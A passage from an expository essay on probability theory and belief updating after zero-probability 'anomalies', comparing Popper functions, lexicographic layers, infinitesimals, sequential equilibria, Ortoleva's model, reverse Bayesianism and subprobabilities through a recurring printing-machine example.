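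Whiting uses a similar result to criticise Popper. Suppose someone picks a point at random on the Earth's surface and it lies on the equator. The probability that it is in the western hemisphere should be 1/2, but Whiting derives a probability of 1 for the western hemisphere and 1 for the eastern. The calculation uses an extra axiom that treats every condition of probability zero like a contradiction, which turns Popper's system into the Unit system. Whiting leaves open whether this axiom follows from Popper's axioms. Makinson's comparison implies that it doesn't, because the Hosiasson-Lindenbaum system keeps Popper's axioms and still gives a proper distribution when a consistent condition has probability zero.

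Makinson explains the difference using two operations from belief change theory. Expansion adds a new belief and keeps all the old ones, even any that conflict with it. Revision also adds the new belief but removes enough old ones to avoid a contradiction. Under the Unit system, an agent that was certain of seeing A or B remains certain of it after seeing C, and so ends up certain of everything. Under the Hosiasson-Lindenbaum system, the probability of "A or B" drops from 1 to 0. Earman recommends full conditional probabilities over other Popper functions for a similar reason: an agent that might observe any possible event needs a usable distribution for each one.

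Rényi was trying to solve a different problem. Csorgo (1961) explains in *Axioms for Conditional Probability Spaces* that some problems call for weights with an infinite total, which we cannot rescale to sum to one. *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces* (2019) gives the same motive for Rényi's 1955 axioms. Suppose the agent starts watching the machine at an unknown point in an endless print run and has no reason to favour any position. If every position has a weight of 1, the total is infinite. But if the agent learns that the position is between 1 and 100, it can give each of those positions a probability of 1/100. Statisticians often use such weights, which they call improper priors.

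Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2016), in *Conditional probability and improper priors*, describe the version of the theory that Rényi published in 1970. Its conditions form a "bunch", a collection of events that contains the union of any two of its members, excludes the impossible event, and includes a sequence of events that together cover every outcome. Probabilities are countably additive, whereas Popper functions usually need only finite additivity. If one condition lies within another, it must have positive probability given the larger one. Taraldsen and Lindqvist show that all the conditional probabilities then come from a single measure m, which is unique except for its scale:

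P(E|B) = m(E and B) / m(B).

The measure m may have an infinite total, but m(B) must be finite and above zero, so this version does not help with anomalies. If the machine has finitely many possible outcomes, the bunch always contains the event that one of them occurs. C lies within that event, so the agent can condition on C only if C already had positive probability.

The 1955 version is more general and allows conditions of probability zero. Rényi showed that it can use an ordered family of measures, in which each condition has a finite, positive size under exactly one measure. Volume, area and length work this way. A square has zero volume, a finite area and an infinite length, so an agent that learned that a point lay in the square would use area to assign probabilities.

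### A sequence of distributions

A lexicographic probability system is a list of ordinary probability distributions in order of priority. The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed the modern version in 1991. To condition on an event, the agent finds the first distribution that gives the event a positive probability and applies the ratio formula to it. Halpern suggests picturing an agent that ranks its hypotheses about how the world works. The agent uses the top hypothesis until an observation refutes it, then moves to the next one that allows the observation.

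For the printing machine, two layers are enough:

| Outcome | Top layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0 |
| B | 0.26 | 0 |
| C, from a sensor fault | 0 | 0.75 |
| C, from a new regime | 0 | 0.25 |

While the machine prints As and Bs, the agent uses only the top layer. When a C appears, the top layer gives it probability zero, so the agent turns to the second layer and gives a fault a probability of 0.75. CONTINUE is worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70, which is more than the 0.60 from CHECK, so the agent continues. An agent whose second layer divided C evenly between the two causes would value CONTINUE at only 0.50 and would check. Both agents make the same predictions until the C appears, so nobody could tell them apart by comparing their predictions with the As and Bs.

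The second layer determines what the agent concludes from an anomaly, as the ratio between the two tiny floors did. But the designer now writes the ratio directly into the second layer, as three to one, without taking any probability away from A and B.

The second layer can also describe whole sequences of symbols, which allows the agent to learn after an anomaly. Suppose that under a fault, H1 and H2 still describe the machine, but the camera misreads one symbol in 100 as a C. Under a new regime, half of all symbols are Cs. After one C, the probability of a fault is 0.75, and the agent still expects mostly As and Bs. If a second C follows immediately, the weights are 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 for a fault and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the new regime. The probability of a fault falls to about 0.06, so the agent checks. The catch-all with fixed predictions could not do this, because a single C left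 H1 and H2 at zero permanently.

Layers also mostly prevent the agent from exploiting a contradiction. A lexicographic agent compares the expected payoffs of its actions under the top layer and uses lower layers only to break ties. At the lever, the top layer gives an A probability 1, so pulling is worth 0.5 and CHECK is worth 0.6. The agent chooses CHECK whether the program's stored value for the excluded outcome is 1,000 or a million. If CHECK also paid 0.5, however, the agent would compare the two actions under the second layer, and if that layer gave the excluded outcome even a small probability, the stored value could make it pull the lever. In that case, an agent that plans with the unconditional probabilities of a Popper function would be indifferent between the two actions and would need another way to choose.

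### When the representations are equivalent

Any lexicographic system determines a Popper function, because the rule of using the first layer that gives the condition positive probability works for every condition that some layer allows. In 1994 the economist Peter Hammond proved the converse for cases where there are finitely many outcomes and the agent can condition on any possible event. Every such Popper function comes from exactly one sequence of layers in which no two layers share an outcome. Halpern extends this result to Popper functions that allow fewer conditions.

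The proof also shows how to find the layers. We start with the smallest event that has probability 1, which for the machine is "A or B", and the probabilities within it form the top layer. We then suppose that this event did not happen and find the smallest event that now has probability 1. This is C with its two causes, which form the second layer. We repeat this until no permitted condition remains. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already proved a similar result for infinite outcome spaces in 1986, assuming countable additivity and a slightly weaker rule about how layers may overlap.

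Without countable additivity, the equivalence fails. Halpern gives an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which someone draws a natural number and all numbers are equally likely. If the number drawn is known to be in some finite set, each member of that set has the same probability. A Popper function can represent this, but a sequence of layers cannot. Some layer would have to give every number the same positive probability, and if that probability were more than 1/N, the probabilities of the first N numbers would add up to more than one. Rényi's approach can represent this lottery because it allows measures with an infinite total, such as the one that counts the members of a set.

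In another of Halpern's examples, each number is infinitely more probable than the one before it. The layer for 2 would have to be above the layer for 1, the layer for 3 above that, and so on, so there could be no top layer.

The equivalence can also fail with only four outcomes if the agent can condition on too few events. Suppose it can condition only on pairs of the outcomes w, x, y and z. It considers y twice as likely as w, w as likely as x, x twice as likely as z, and z as likely as y. Each judgement makes sense alone, but together they imply that y is four times as likely as itself. The chain rule doesn't rule this out, because no pair contains another. If the agent could also condition on the set of all four outcomes, the axioms would rule it out.

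We can also combine layers into one distribution using an infinitesimal ε. With two layers, the combined distribution is (1 − ε) times the top layer plus ε times the second. For the machine, C then has probability ε, and C from a fault has probability 0.75ε. By the ratio formula, the probability of a fault after a C is 0.75. Halpern proves that with finitely many outcomes, layers and infinitesimals can represent exactly the same rankings of bets. With infinitely many outcomes, infinitesimals can represent some rankings that layers cannot.

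The philosopher Vann McGee proved in 1994 that we can obtain every Popper function from infinitesimal probabilities by rounding the conditional probabilities to the nearest real number. He concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Brickhill and Horsten reach a similar conclusion about their own version of infinitesimal probability. They call the links between it, Popper functions and lexicographic probability a "virtuous triangle".

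Halpern disagrees because the rounding removes information that can affect decisions. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε and tails with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε is infinitesimal. An agent who knows this prefers a prize of 1 on heads to the same prize on tails, but switches to tails if the prize there is larger by any non-infinitesimal amount. A Popper function that gives both sides a probability of 1/2 can't represent these preferences. Brickhill and Horsten accept that infinitesimals allow finer comparisons, but note that one could regard the extra detail as unjustified. All three approaches can give a fault a probability of 0.75 after an agent observes a C, so the rounding makes little difference there unless two actions would otherwise be exactly tied.

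### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

A full conditional probability gives one distribution for each event. The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox shows that one may not be enough, since the right answer for the point on the Greenwich circle depended on what the agent had measured. In *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025) obtain both 1/2 and 1/3 for the probability that a randomly placed object on a known meridian is within 30° of the equator.

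To get 1/2, we replace the meridian with the thin wedge between it and a neighbouring meridian. The wedge is widest at the equator and narrows to a point at each pole, so half its area lies within 30° of the equator. To get 1/3, we replace the meridian with a thin strip of constant width. The strip runs through 180° of latitude, and 60° of that lies within 30° of the equator. Both shapes shrink to the same meridian, but the probability stays near 1/2 in one case and 1/3 in the other. Yan and colleagues make the general point that if we try to define the probability given an event of probability zero as a limit, using a sequence of larger events that close in on it, different sequences can have different limits.

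The same problem arises without spheres. Trésor and Lukashchuk also take two independent quantities, X and Y, each with a standard normal distribution, and ask about X given that the two are equal. If we learn this as X − Y = 0, the most likely values of X are those near 0, but if we learn it as X/Y = 1, the density of X at 0 is zero. The answers differ because, on a graph of X against Y, the points with a difference close to 0 form a strip of constant width, while those with a ratio close to 1 form a wedge that narrows to nothing at the origin. Bungert and Wacker (2020) argue in *The lion in the attic* that almost any distribution could be the answer unless we add something to the problem.

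Andrei Kolmogorov's solution was to condition on a partition, which is a full list of the alternatives that a measurement could reveal. If the agent measures longitude, the alternatives are the meridians, and its probabilities given each meridian must average to the probability it had before measuring. Half of the Earth's surface lies within 30° of the equator, so the average for that region must be 1/2. An agent that planned to answer 1/3 for every meridian would know before measuring that its probability was about to fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The three axioms of a full conditional probability allow such a plan, because the chain rule does not require averages to match over infinitely many conditions that each have probability zero.

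Even a partition doesn't determine the conditional probability given a single meridian, since changing it for one meridian out of infinitely many leaves the average the same. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) contrasts this with Émile Borel's view that the description of the measurement should be realistic enough to divide the possibilities into events of positive probability. On that view, an exact longitude is shorthand for a very narrow range. The paper considers some such requirement necessary "to rule out nonsense".

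A designer can apply Borel's advice to a full conditional probability by including the instrument in the description of each outcome. "The longitude meter read zero" and "the meter for distance from the plane read zero" are then different events, and the agent can have a different distribution for each. This approach suits an agent whose hypotheses are about its observations.

Trésor and Lukashchuk instead add a measure of distance that reflects how the instrument makes errors. They tested this in simulations of an object with an unknown orientation, with 2,000 trials for each condition. When the analysis used the same measure of distance as the instrument, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true value about 90 per cent of the time. The analysis that did not use this measure could be miscalibrated, especially when the sensor was noisy.

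Their method requires every region around the observation, however small, to have positive probability. A meridian meets this requirement, but C does not, because the regions close to it have probability zero. The agent's original probabilities therefore supply no sequence whose limit we could take. We could invent a sequence in which the probability of a fault shrinks to zero as 3t and that of a new regime as t, and the probability of a fault given C would always be 0.75. If both shrank as t, it would always be 0.5. C has probability zero in the limit of both sequences, so choosing between them is the same as choosing the second layer.

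### Earman's objections

Earman argues that full conditional probabilities only postpone the problem. After the agent conditions on F, its new probability for E given G is its old probability for E given both F and G. If F and G are incompatible, no such value exists, so the new function is no longer full. Earman concludes that the agent must choose another full conditional probability after every update, just as an agent that wants to stay regular must restore its missing probabilities.

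This objection is weaker if the agent conditions on its entire history of observations. After the agent sees a C, its history might become C then A, but it can never begin with a B. Each later history extends the earlier one, so the agent loses only conditions that are incompatible with what it has already observed, and it will never need those again. The original function still has a distribution for every history that can follow.

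This also works for several anomalies. Suppose the second layer gives probability zero to three Cs in a row, and the machine prints three Cs. Under Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's rule for conditioning, the agent keeps every layer that gives its observations positive probability, so it still has a third layer that allows three Cs. The designer has to write that layer before the agent starts learning, but the agent doesn't have to invent a new function after each surprise.

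Game theorists use the same structure for players who remember everything they have seen. The events such a player might learn form a tree, in which any two events are either nested or incompatible. Halpern proves that every countably additive system of conditional probabilities on such a tree comes from some sequence of layers. The tree doesn't need to contain every describable event.

Earman's objection does apply to an agent that learns something incompatible with its earlier evidence, like the agent that conditioned on a B and then found an A in the paper log. The designer can prevent this by having the agent condition on "the camera showed B" and then on "the paper log shows A", which are compatible. But the agent then needs probabilities for every combination of camera images and log entries. It must also remember enough of its history, because it would lose its lower layers if it stored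 only the current weights of H1 and H2. It still can't handle an umbrella that was never in the outcome space, because the function has no value for it.

Earman extends the objection to uncertain evidence. A full conditional probability supplies the probabilities given C that Jeffrey's rule lacked. If a blurred picture raises the probability of C from zero to 0.3, the probability of a new regime therefore becomes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. But this update yields only new unconditional probabilities, and Earman points out that many full conditional probabilities are compatible with those. The reply about nested histories does not apply directly, since the agent has not learned that any event occurred. A software agent can avoid the difficulty by conditioning on the image file it received, if its outcome space includes such files.

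Earman also objects that "Choose some full conditional probability" is "empty advice", because it amounts to telling the agent to pick any way of revising its beliefs. This is correct for the machine, since every probability of a fault from 0 to 1 satisfies the three axioms and agrees with everything the agent believed before the C. The agent continues if it picks 0.75 and checks if it picks 0.5.

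One could reply that Bayesian theory doesn't choose an agent's prior either, and that a second layer is a prior for use after an anomaly. Evidence can also reduce the effect of the choice of second layer. With the misreading rates above, an agent that assigns a fault probability of 0.75 after the first C lowers it to about 0.06 after the second, and one that assigns 0.5 lowers it to about 0.02, so both then check. However, the agent has to make its first decision after a single C, when the second layer has the most influence.

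More evidence will not help if the second layer itself contains a zero. Suppose it gives a fault a probability of 1 and a new regime a probability of 0. The agent then satisfies all three axioms, but it treats every C as a misreading, keeps its old predictions about the machine and chooses CONTINUE even after a hundred Cs in a row. Earman suggests that Bayesians look for further principles to narrow the choice, such as a requirement to change one's beliefs as little as possible.

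## Choosing what to believe once every hypothesis has failed

An agent that follows Earman's suggestion and changes its beliefs as little as possible after an anomaly needs a way to measure the change. The usual measure is relative entropy. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each possibility's new probability to its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities. Vandenburgh (2021), in *Learning as Hypothesis Testing*, describes minimising relative entropy as a common way to extend Bayesian learning to news that conditioning can't handle. But minimising relative entropy does not help after a C, because the old probability of C was zero. Every distribution that gives C any probability is therefore infinitely far from the agent's old beliefs, and none is closest.

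Other measures do pick out a closest distribution. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, study agents that move to the nearest belief compatible with what they observed, under many different measures of distance. If the agent uses straight-line distance, it divides the probability of the ruled-out possibilities equally among the remaining ones. After a C, a sensor fault and a new regime each get 0.5, so the agent checks. But if the designer lists a dirty lens and a broken chip as separate possibilities, without changing the machine, all three causes get 1/3. The probability of a fault then rises to 2/3 and CONTINUE is worth about 0.63, so the agent continues.

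The smallest change can also be a bad one. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, someone thinks that rain and the cancellation of an outdoor party are independent and each have a probability of 1/2, then learns that the party will be cancelled if it rains. Minimising relative entropy rules out the case in which it rains and the party goes ahead, and gives each of the other three cases a probability of 1/3. The probability of rain falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the news was about the party, not the weather. Someone who knows that rain causes cancellations would keep the probability of rain at 1/2 and raise the probability of cancellation to 3/4.

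The designer still has to decide which fallback beliefs are reasonable, even if the agent treats the C as a message and applies Bayes' rule to joint probabilities for messages and their causes. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) shows that essentially any way of updating follows from Bayes' rule under some joint distribution, so this approach adds almost nothing if the agent doesn't know what process generates the messages.

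### Beliefs as limits of mistakes

Game theorists face this problem even in simple games. A player may avoid a move because of how an opponent would respond to it, so a full account of the game has to include that response even though both players are certain the move will not happen.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with this by giving every player beliefs at every point in the game, including points the players expect never to reach. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy must be the best at every point, given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, which roughly means we can obtain them by supposing that players make every possible mistake with some small probability, applying Bayes' rule, and letting those probabilities shrink to zero.

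Suppose the printing machine has an operator, who can leave it alone, knock the camera or upgrade the machine. Knocking the camera produces a C through a sensor fault, and upgrading the machine produces a C through a new regime. The agent sees only the C, and its payoffs for CHECK and CONTINUE are the same as before. The operator's payoffs are:

| Operator's action | If the agent would CHECK after a C | If the agent would CONTINUE after a C |
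|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine alone | 2 | 2 |
| Knock the camera | 1 | 1 |
| Upgrade the machine | 3 | 0 |

If the agent is certain that the operator will leave the machine alone, a C has probability zero. We can give the agent beliefs for that case by letting the operator make mistakes at rates that depend on a small number t, and then letting t shrink to zero:

| Chance of knocking the camera | Chance of upgrading | Probability of a fault given C, in the limit | Agent's choice |
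|---|---|---|---|
| 3t | t | 0.75 | CONTINUE |
| t | t | 0.5 | CHECK |
| t | t² | 1 | CONTINUE |
| t² | t | 0 | CHECK |

The mistake rates affect both the agent's response to a surprise and whether it was right to expect the operator to leave the machine alone. If the agent would continue after a C, the operator does best by leaving the machine alone, so the expectation was correct and the two strategies form a sequential equilibrium. If the agent would check, the operator can earn 3 by upgrading, so the expectation no longer holds. Kreps and Wilson allow any mistake rates, so the equilibrium in which the agent continues satisfies their definition. Another equilibrium, in which the operator upgrades and the agent checks, also satisfies it.

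Roger Myerson introduced conditional probability systems in 1986 as full conditional probabilities for games with finitely many outcomes. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) cites Myerson's result that these systems are equivalent to the limits of beliefs in sequential equilibria. It also recounts Kreps and Wilson's interpretation of these limits, in which a surprised player moves to the "second most likely hypothesis", then the third, and so on, much as an agent moves down its lexicographic layers. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) finds that a single alternative theory of how the opponents are playing cannot always explain the limit beliefs, so this interpretation needs care.

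The equilibrium in which the agent continues faces an important objection. Knocking the camera always earns the operator 1, while leaving the machine alone always earns 2, so an operator who understood the game would never knock the camera on purpose. Upgrading could earn 3. If the operator acted deliberately, the C must have come from an upgrade, and the agent should check. An operator who expects this will upgrade, so the equilibrium no longer holds. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. A player using it treats a surprising move as deliberate if some belief about the rest of the game would have made the move sensible, and as a mistake otherwise.

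Forward induction gives a clear answer here, but it assumes that the agent knows the operator's payoffs and that the operator is competent. A clumsy operator might knock the camera every week. If the C came from dust on the lens, there is no deliberate choice to interpret, so the agent has to use the relative rates of accidents instead. A designer may be able to estimate these rates from similar machines, even if this machine has never had an accident.

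A designer can settle either approach before the agent starts, by choosing the mistake rates or by writing down the operator's payoffs. If the resulting beliefs obey the chain rule, nobody can lead the agent into a certain loss by offering it bets at different times. The agent accepts early bets only if their expected payoff is at least zero, so there is at least one outcome it considered possible in which those bets don't lose money. Bets it accepts after a C have no effect unless a C appears, so they can't make that outcome worse. Once a C has appeared, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian whose prior is its fallback belief. An agent that gives a fault a probability of 0.75 and one that gives it 0.5 can both avoid certain losses in this way, so this criterion can't determine which of them is right.

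### Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing model

A prior can also fail without giving anything a probability of zero. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, considers someone who believes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and then sees heads and tails alternate over many tosses. Conditioning leads this person to conclude that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, when the obvious conclusion is that the coin alternates. The person could have included alternation in the prior, but Weinstein thinks anticipating every pattern like this may be unmanageable, and compares it to making a chess player choose an entire strategy before the game.

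In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, Ortoleva (2010) proposed a model that covers both failures of this kind and true anomalies. The agent has several candidate priors, a "prior over priors" that gives each candidate a probability, and a threshold. It starts by adopting the most probable candidate. If that candidate gave an observation a probability above the threshold, the agent conditions on the observation in the usual way. Otherwise, it reconsiders all the candidates and multiplies each one's probability by the probability that the candidate gave to the observation. It then adopts the candidate with the highest product and conditions it on the observation.

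For the printing machine, suppose there are three candidates and the threshold is zero. The faulty-camera and new-regime candidates both keep A and B in the same proportions, so we only need to track whether each symbol is a C:

| Candidate | Prior over priors | Probability of a C | Product after one C | Product after a C and five other symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mixture | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
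| Faulty camera | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| New regime | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0500 | 0.0016 |

After one C, the agent adopts the new-regime candidate and checks. It had originally considered a faulty camera twice as likely, but it chooses the new regime because that candidate gave the C a much higher probability. An agent with lexicographic layers would instead use the first layer that gave the C any nonzero probability.

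The agent is now certain of a new regime, whereas an agent that averaged over the candidates would give the new regime a probability of about 0.96. But if the next five symbols are all As and Bs, the faulty-camera candidate has the higher product, and the agent becomes certain of a fault instead. It can therefore recover from a wrong first guess, but only by switching directly from one certainty to another.

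A threshold above zero makes the agent reconsider its prior even after observations that were merely unlikely. Luo and Qian (2022), in *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating*, give an example with a threshold of 0.02. The agent's prior gives two possibilities a probability of 0.01 each and a third a probability of zero. The agent then learns that one of these three is true. Conditioning would give the first two 0.5 each. But their total prior probability, 0.02, is not above the threshold, so the agent adopts a different candidate, which gives the three possibilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The agent now gives some probability to a possibility it had ruled out, even though it could have conditioned its original prior on the observation. Luo and Qian also prove that the agent's final beliefs do not depend on the order in which it receives its information, as long as the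 information is not contradictory.

Ortoleva derives the model from assumptions about how the agent chooses. At every stage the agent maximises expected utility, and news does not change how it ranks prizes. It is also indifferent between actions that differ only in cases the news has ruled out. This last assumption excludes an agent that ignores an anomaly by keeping its old beliefs, like the "stubborn" agent in Dominiak and colleagues' paper on ordered surprises. Such an agent would violate the assumption by still caring about payoffs that depend on the symbol having been an A.

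The remaining assumption, Dynamic Coherence, prevents circular changes of belief. If learning of a C would make the agent certain that the camera is faulty, and learning of a faulty camera would make it certain that there had been a C, then the agent must have the same preferences after either piece of news. The same applies to longer loops. Ortoleva proves that an agent satisfies all of these assumptions exactly when the model can describe its behaviour.

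Weinstein objects that this restricts the agent very little. If the agent never rules out anything that is consistent with its information, Dynamic Coherence has no effect, and we can choose a prior over priors to fit almost any way of updating. *Inertial Updating* also supports this point by showing that Dominiak and colleagues' agents, which move to the nearest belief, behave in exactly the same ways as Ortoleva's. A designer will find a prior over priors no easier to justify than a measure of distance.

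Ortoleva's agent can also break the chain rule. After the C, it is certain of a new regime, so by the chain rule it should remain certain after seeing five As and Bs, which a new regime allows. Instead it becomes certain of a fault. A bookmaker who knows this can exploit it. Just after the C, the bookmaker offers a bet with these payoffs:

- If the next five symbols are all As and Bs, the agent wins 32 under a new regime and loses 2 under a fault.
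- If there is another C among them, the agent loses 1.

The agent is certain of a new regime, under which five symbols without a C have a probability of 1/32. The first bet's expected payoff is 32/32 − 31/32, which is above zero, so the agent accepts. If no C appears, it becomes certain of a fault instead. The bookmaker then offers a second bet that wins the agent 1 under a fault and loses it 33 under a new regime, and the agent accepts that too. It loses 1 in every case.

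Weinstein proves that losses of this kind are small if the agent thinks it is unlikely to switch. The certain loss is at most the probability the agent gives to ever switching, multiplied by the most it can win or lose on bets made after a switch. If an agent gives a 5 per cent probability to ever switching and can never win or lose more than $100 afterwards, its certain loss is at most $5. In the example with the machine, the agent's probability of ever abandoning the new regime is at most 0.0020/0.0500, or 0.04. It has 33 at stake after the switch, so its certain loss is at most 1.32, and the bookmaker took 1.

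A low threshold alone does not keep switches rare, because any particular long sequence is improbable. Under the original H1 and H2, the most likely sequence of 24 symbols is all As, which has a probability just below 0.05. An agent with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore have to reconsider its prior by the 24th symbol, whatever it had seen. Weinstein suggests that an agent that begins to suspect a pattern should specify which future observations would make it switch, while those observations are still improbable. It should also add up their probabilities as it goes and keep the total below a fixed limit, such as 5 per cent. The agent can then form new theories along the way while limiting how much it can lose.

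The risk of a small loss may be worth taking. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that some non-Bayesian rules can outperform Bayesian updating when the truth is not among an agent's hypotheses. But this result doesn't favour any particular list of candidates. In Ortoleva's model, the designer has to write the list before the agent starts. For each possible observation, the list must include at least one candidate that allows it, so the designer may still need a catch-all.

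### Reverse Bayesianism and growing awareness

Ortoleva's model can't handle the drawing of an umbrella, because the umbrella was never in the agent's outcome space. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism for such cases in 2013. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule, for any events E and F that the agent already knew about,

P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F).

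*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies this to an agent that samples objects and finds a new kind. If the agent at the machine assigns a probability of 0.1 to the next symbol being another umbrella, the probability of A falls from 0.74 to 0.666 and that of B from 0.26 to 0.234.

The probability of C stays at zero because its ratio to the probability of A was zero, and the rule preserves that ratio. The agent remains certain that a C will not appear, even though it has just discovered that its list of outcomes was incomplete. Reverse Bayesianism lets an agent give positive probability to outcomes it had never considered, but not to those it had already ruled out.

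Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is wrong even for ordinary positive probabilities. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two of them are having an affair and are not just friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, but reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio of the two probabilities the same.

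Their other example involves a new distinction instead of a new explanation. You wonder whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and then realise that the difficulty of the language also matters. You think the owner would choose a film with simple language, and you associate simple language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy, although you have learned nothing new about the film.

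The machine can produce the same problem as the surprise party. After seeing one B, the agent gives H1 a probability of about 0.23. It then realises that a smudge on the lens might make half of all As look like Bs, and gives the smudge a probability of 1/2. This raises the probability of seeing a B from 0.1 to 0.325 under H1, and from 0.5 to 0.625 under H2. The B is now weaker evidence against H1, whose probability should rise to 0.195/(0.195 + 0.25), or about 0.44, but reverse Bayesianism would leave it at 0.23.

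A defender could reply that the agent should apply the rule to its beliefs from before it saw the B. It would then keep the original ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, add the smudge, and condition on the B again, which gives exactly 0.44. *Unforeseen Evidence* similarly separates these two steps, and notes that an agent's beliefs after it becomes aware of something can also reflect ordinary updating. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) adds that when someone tells us about a new possibility, we may gain information as well as awareness. The defender's reply works well for an agent that keeps a record of its prior and its evidence, but less well for the cinema, since you would need to recover what you believed about the film before you knew anything about the owner.

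In an experiment by Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues, participants did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when an unforeseen change left parts of the old world in place. The researchers contrast this with situations in which a regime change is possible. Those situations are harder for the agent too, because an umbrella might mean that the old ratio of As to Bs no longer applies.

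A designer can choose reverse Bayesianism in advance, but can't yet specify how much probability each new possibility will receive. Karni and Vierø later extended their approach to agents that expect to become aware of something new. Such an agent can set aside some probability for unforeseen outcomes, much like a catch-all, and give each outcome a share when the agent discovers it.

Keeping the old ratios does protect the agent from one kind of loss. Suppose noticing the umbrella would make the agent lower the probability of A from 0.74 to 0.60, given that the next symbol is an A or a B. A bookmaker who knew this could sell the agent a ticket on A for 0.74 and buy it back for 0.60, with both sales refunded if the next symbol was neither. The bookmaker would gain 0.14 if an A or a B appeared and lose nothing otherwise. An agent that raises H1 from 0.23 to 0.44 after thinking of the smudge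 is open to the same kind of trade. But the bookmaker can plan this trade only if they know the agent is about to think of the smudge, and the agent could avoid the loss only by keeping a probability it now has good reason to change.

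## Letting probability go missing when hypotheses are contradicted

Every method so far gives the agent probabilities that sum to one after an anomaly, but each needs the designer to supply something extra, such as a floor, a second layer or a list of candidate priors. The agent could instead let its probabilities sum to less than one. Conditioning has two steps, discarding and rescaling, and only rescaling can fail. Adams and Jacobs (2015), in *A Type Theory for Probabilistic and Bayesian Reasoning*, treat these steps as separate operations called "assert" and "normalise".

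### Subprobabilities and missing mass

A subprobability is an assignment of probabilities whose total may be less than one, and its missing mass is the amount by which the total falls short. When the machine prints a B, H1 keeps 0.06 and H2 keeps 0.20. If the agent doesn't divide these values by their total, it has a subprobability with a total of 0.26 and a missing mass of 0.74. When the machine prints a C, both hypotheses keep 0 and the missing mass is 1. The agent can therefore record, without dividing by zero, that its hypotheses have failed.

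On this reading, the gap measures inconsistency, meaning how much of the agent's earlier belief conflicts with what it now knows. *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a puzzle. A governor has picked one of three condemned prisoners at random to pardon. The first prisoner asks the warden to name someone who will die. The warden never lies, never names the prisoner who asked, and picks at random if both of the others will die. The warden names the second prisoner. This answer is consistent with the governor having pardoned the first prisoner (1/6) or the third (1/3), so half of the probability is missing. Rescaling the remaining half to 1 gives the first prisoner a 1/3 chance of a pardon, the same as before, and the third prisoner 2/3.

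The puzzle belongs to a recent line of work that uses category theory to describe how random processes combine. Older versions required every process to produce an output with total probability one. Di Lavore and colleagues let a process fail with some probability on each input. *Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability* (2025) uses a stricter kind of failure, in which each input yields either a full distribution or nothing. A rescaled Bayesian update has this form, giving a full distribution after an A or a B and nothing after a C.

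An agent can wait until the end of a calculation to rescale, because Di Lavore and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as also rescaling along the way. If the machine prints a B and then an A, the unscaled weights are 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 for H1 and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.100 for H2. Dividing by their total gives H1 a probability of about 0.35, the same as if the agent had rescaled after each symbol.

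After a C there is no probability left to rescale. Di Lavore and colleagues let any distribution count as the rescaled version, so the designer has as much freedom as in choosing a second layer. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) prefer to avoid arbitrary values, so in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* they define the rescaled version of all zeros as all zeros. This convention keeps a program running, but it would leave a planning agent indifferent between all its actions.

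### Zero mass and missing mass

It is easy to confuse an observation that has mass zero with mass that is missing. These three predictions for the next symbol show the difference:

| Prediction | A | B | C | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap, with a zero for C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gap, with no zeros | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The original mixture rules out C but has no missing mass. In the second row, C still has mass zero, and the missing 0.2 isn't assigned to any symbol. If the machine then prints a C, the agent keeps none of its mass. In the third row, none of the three symbols would be an anomaly, but 0.2 is still missing.

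We can turn any subprobability into an ordinary distribution by adding an outcome called "failure" and giving it the missing mass. However, the machine can't print this outcome. If the designer made it an observation, for example by having the camera report "anything else", the agent would have a catch-all outcome and no missing mass.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to whether something has gone wrong. Any long record is improbable, so even a hundred As in a row leave more than 0.9999 of the mass missing, although the agent has seen nothing it considered impossible. The only difference after an anomaly is that the missing mass is exactly 1.

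### Failed observations in probabilistic programs

The same gap appears in probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run. A run fails if it reaches an "observe" statement whose condition is false. *Automated Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs via a Dependent Refinement Type System* (2024) explains that the program then defines a subprobability that leaves out the failed runs. To find a conditional average, we divide by the probability of the valid runs.

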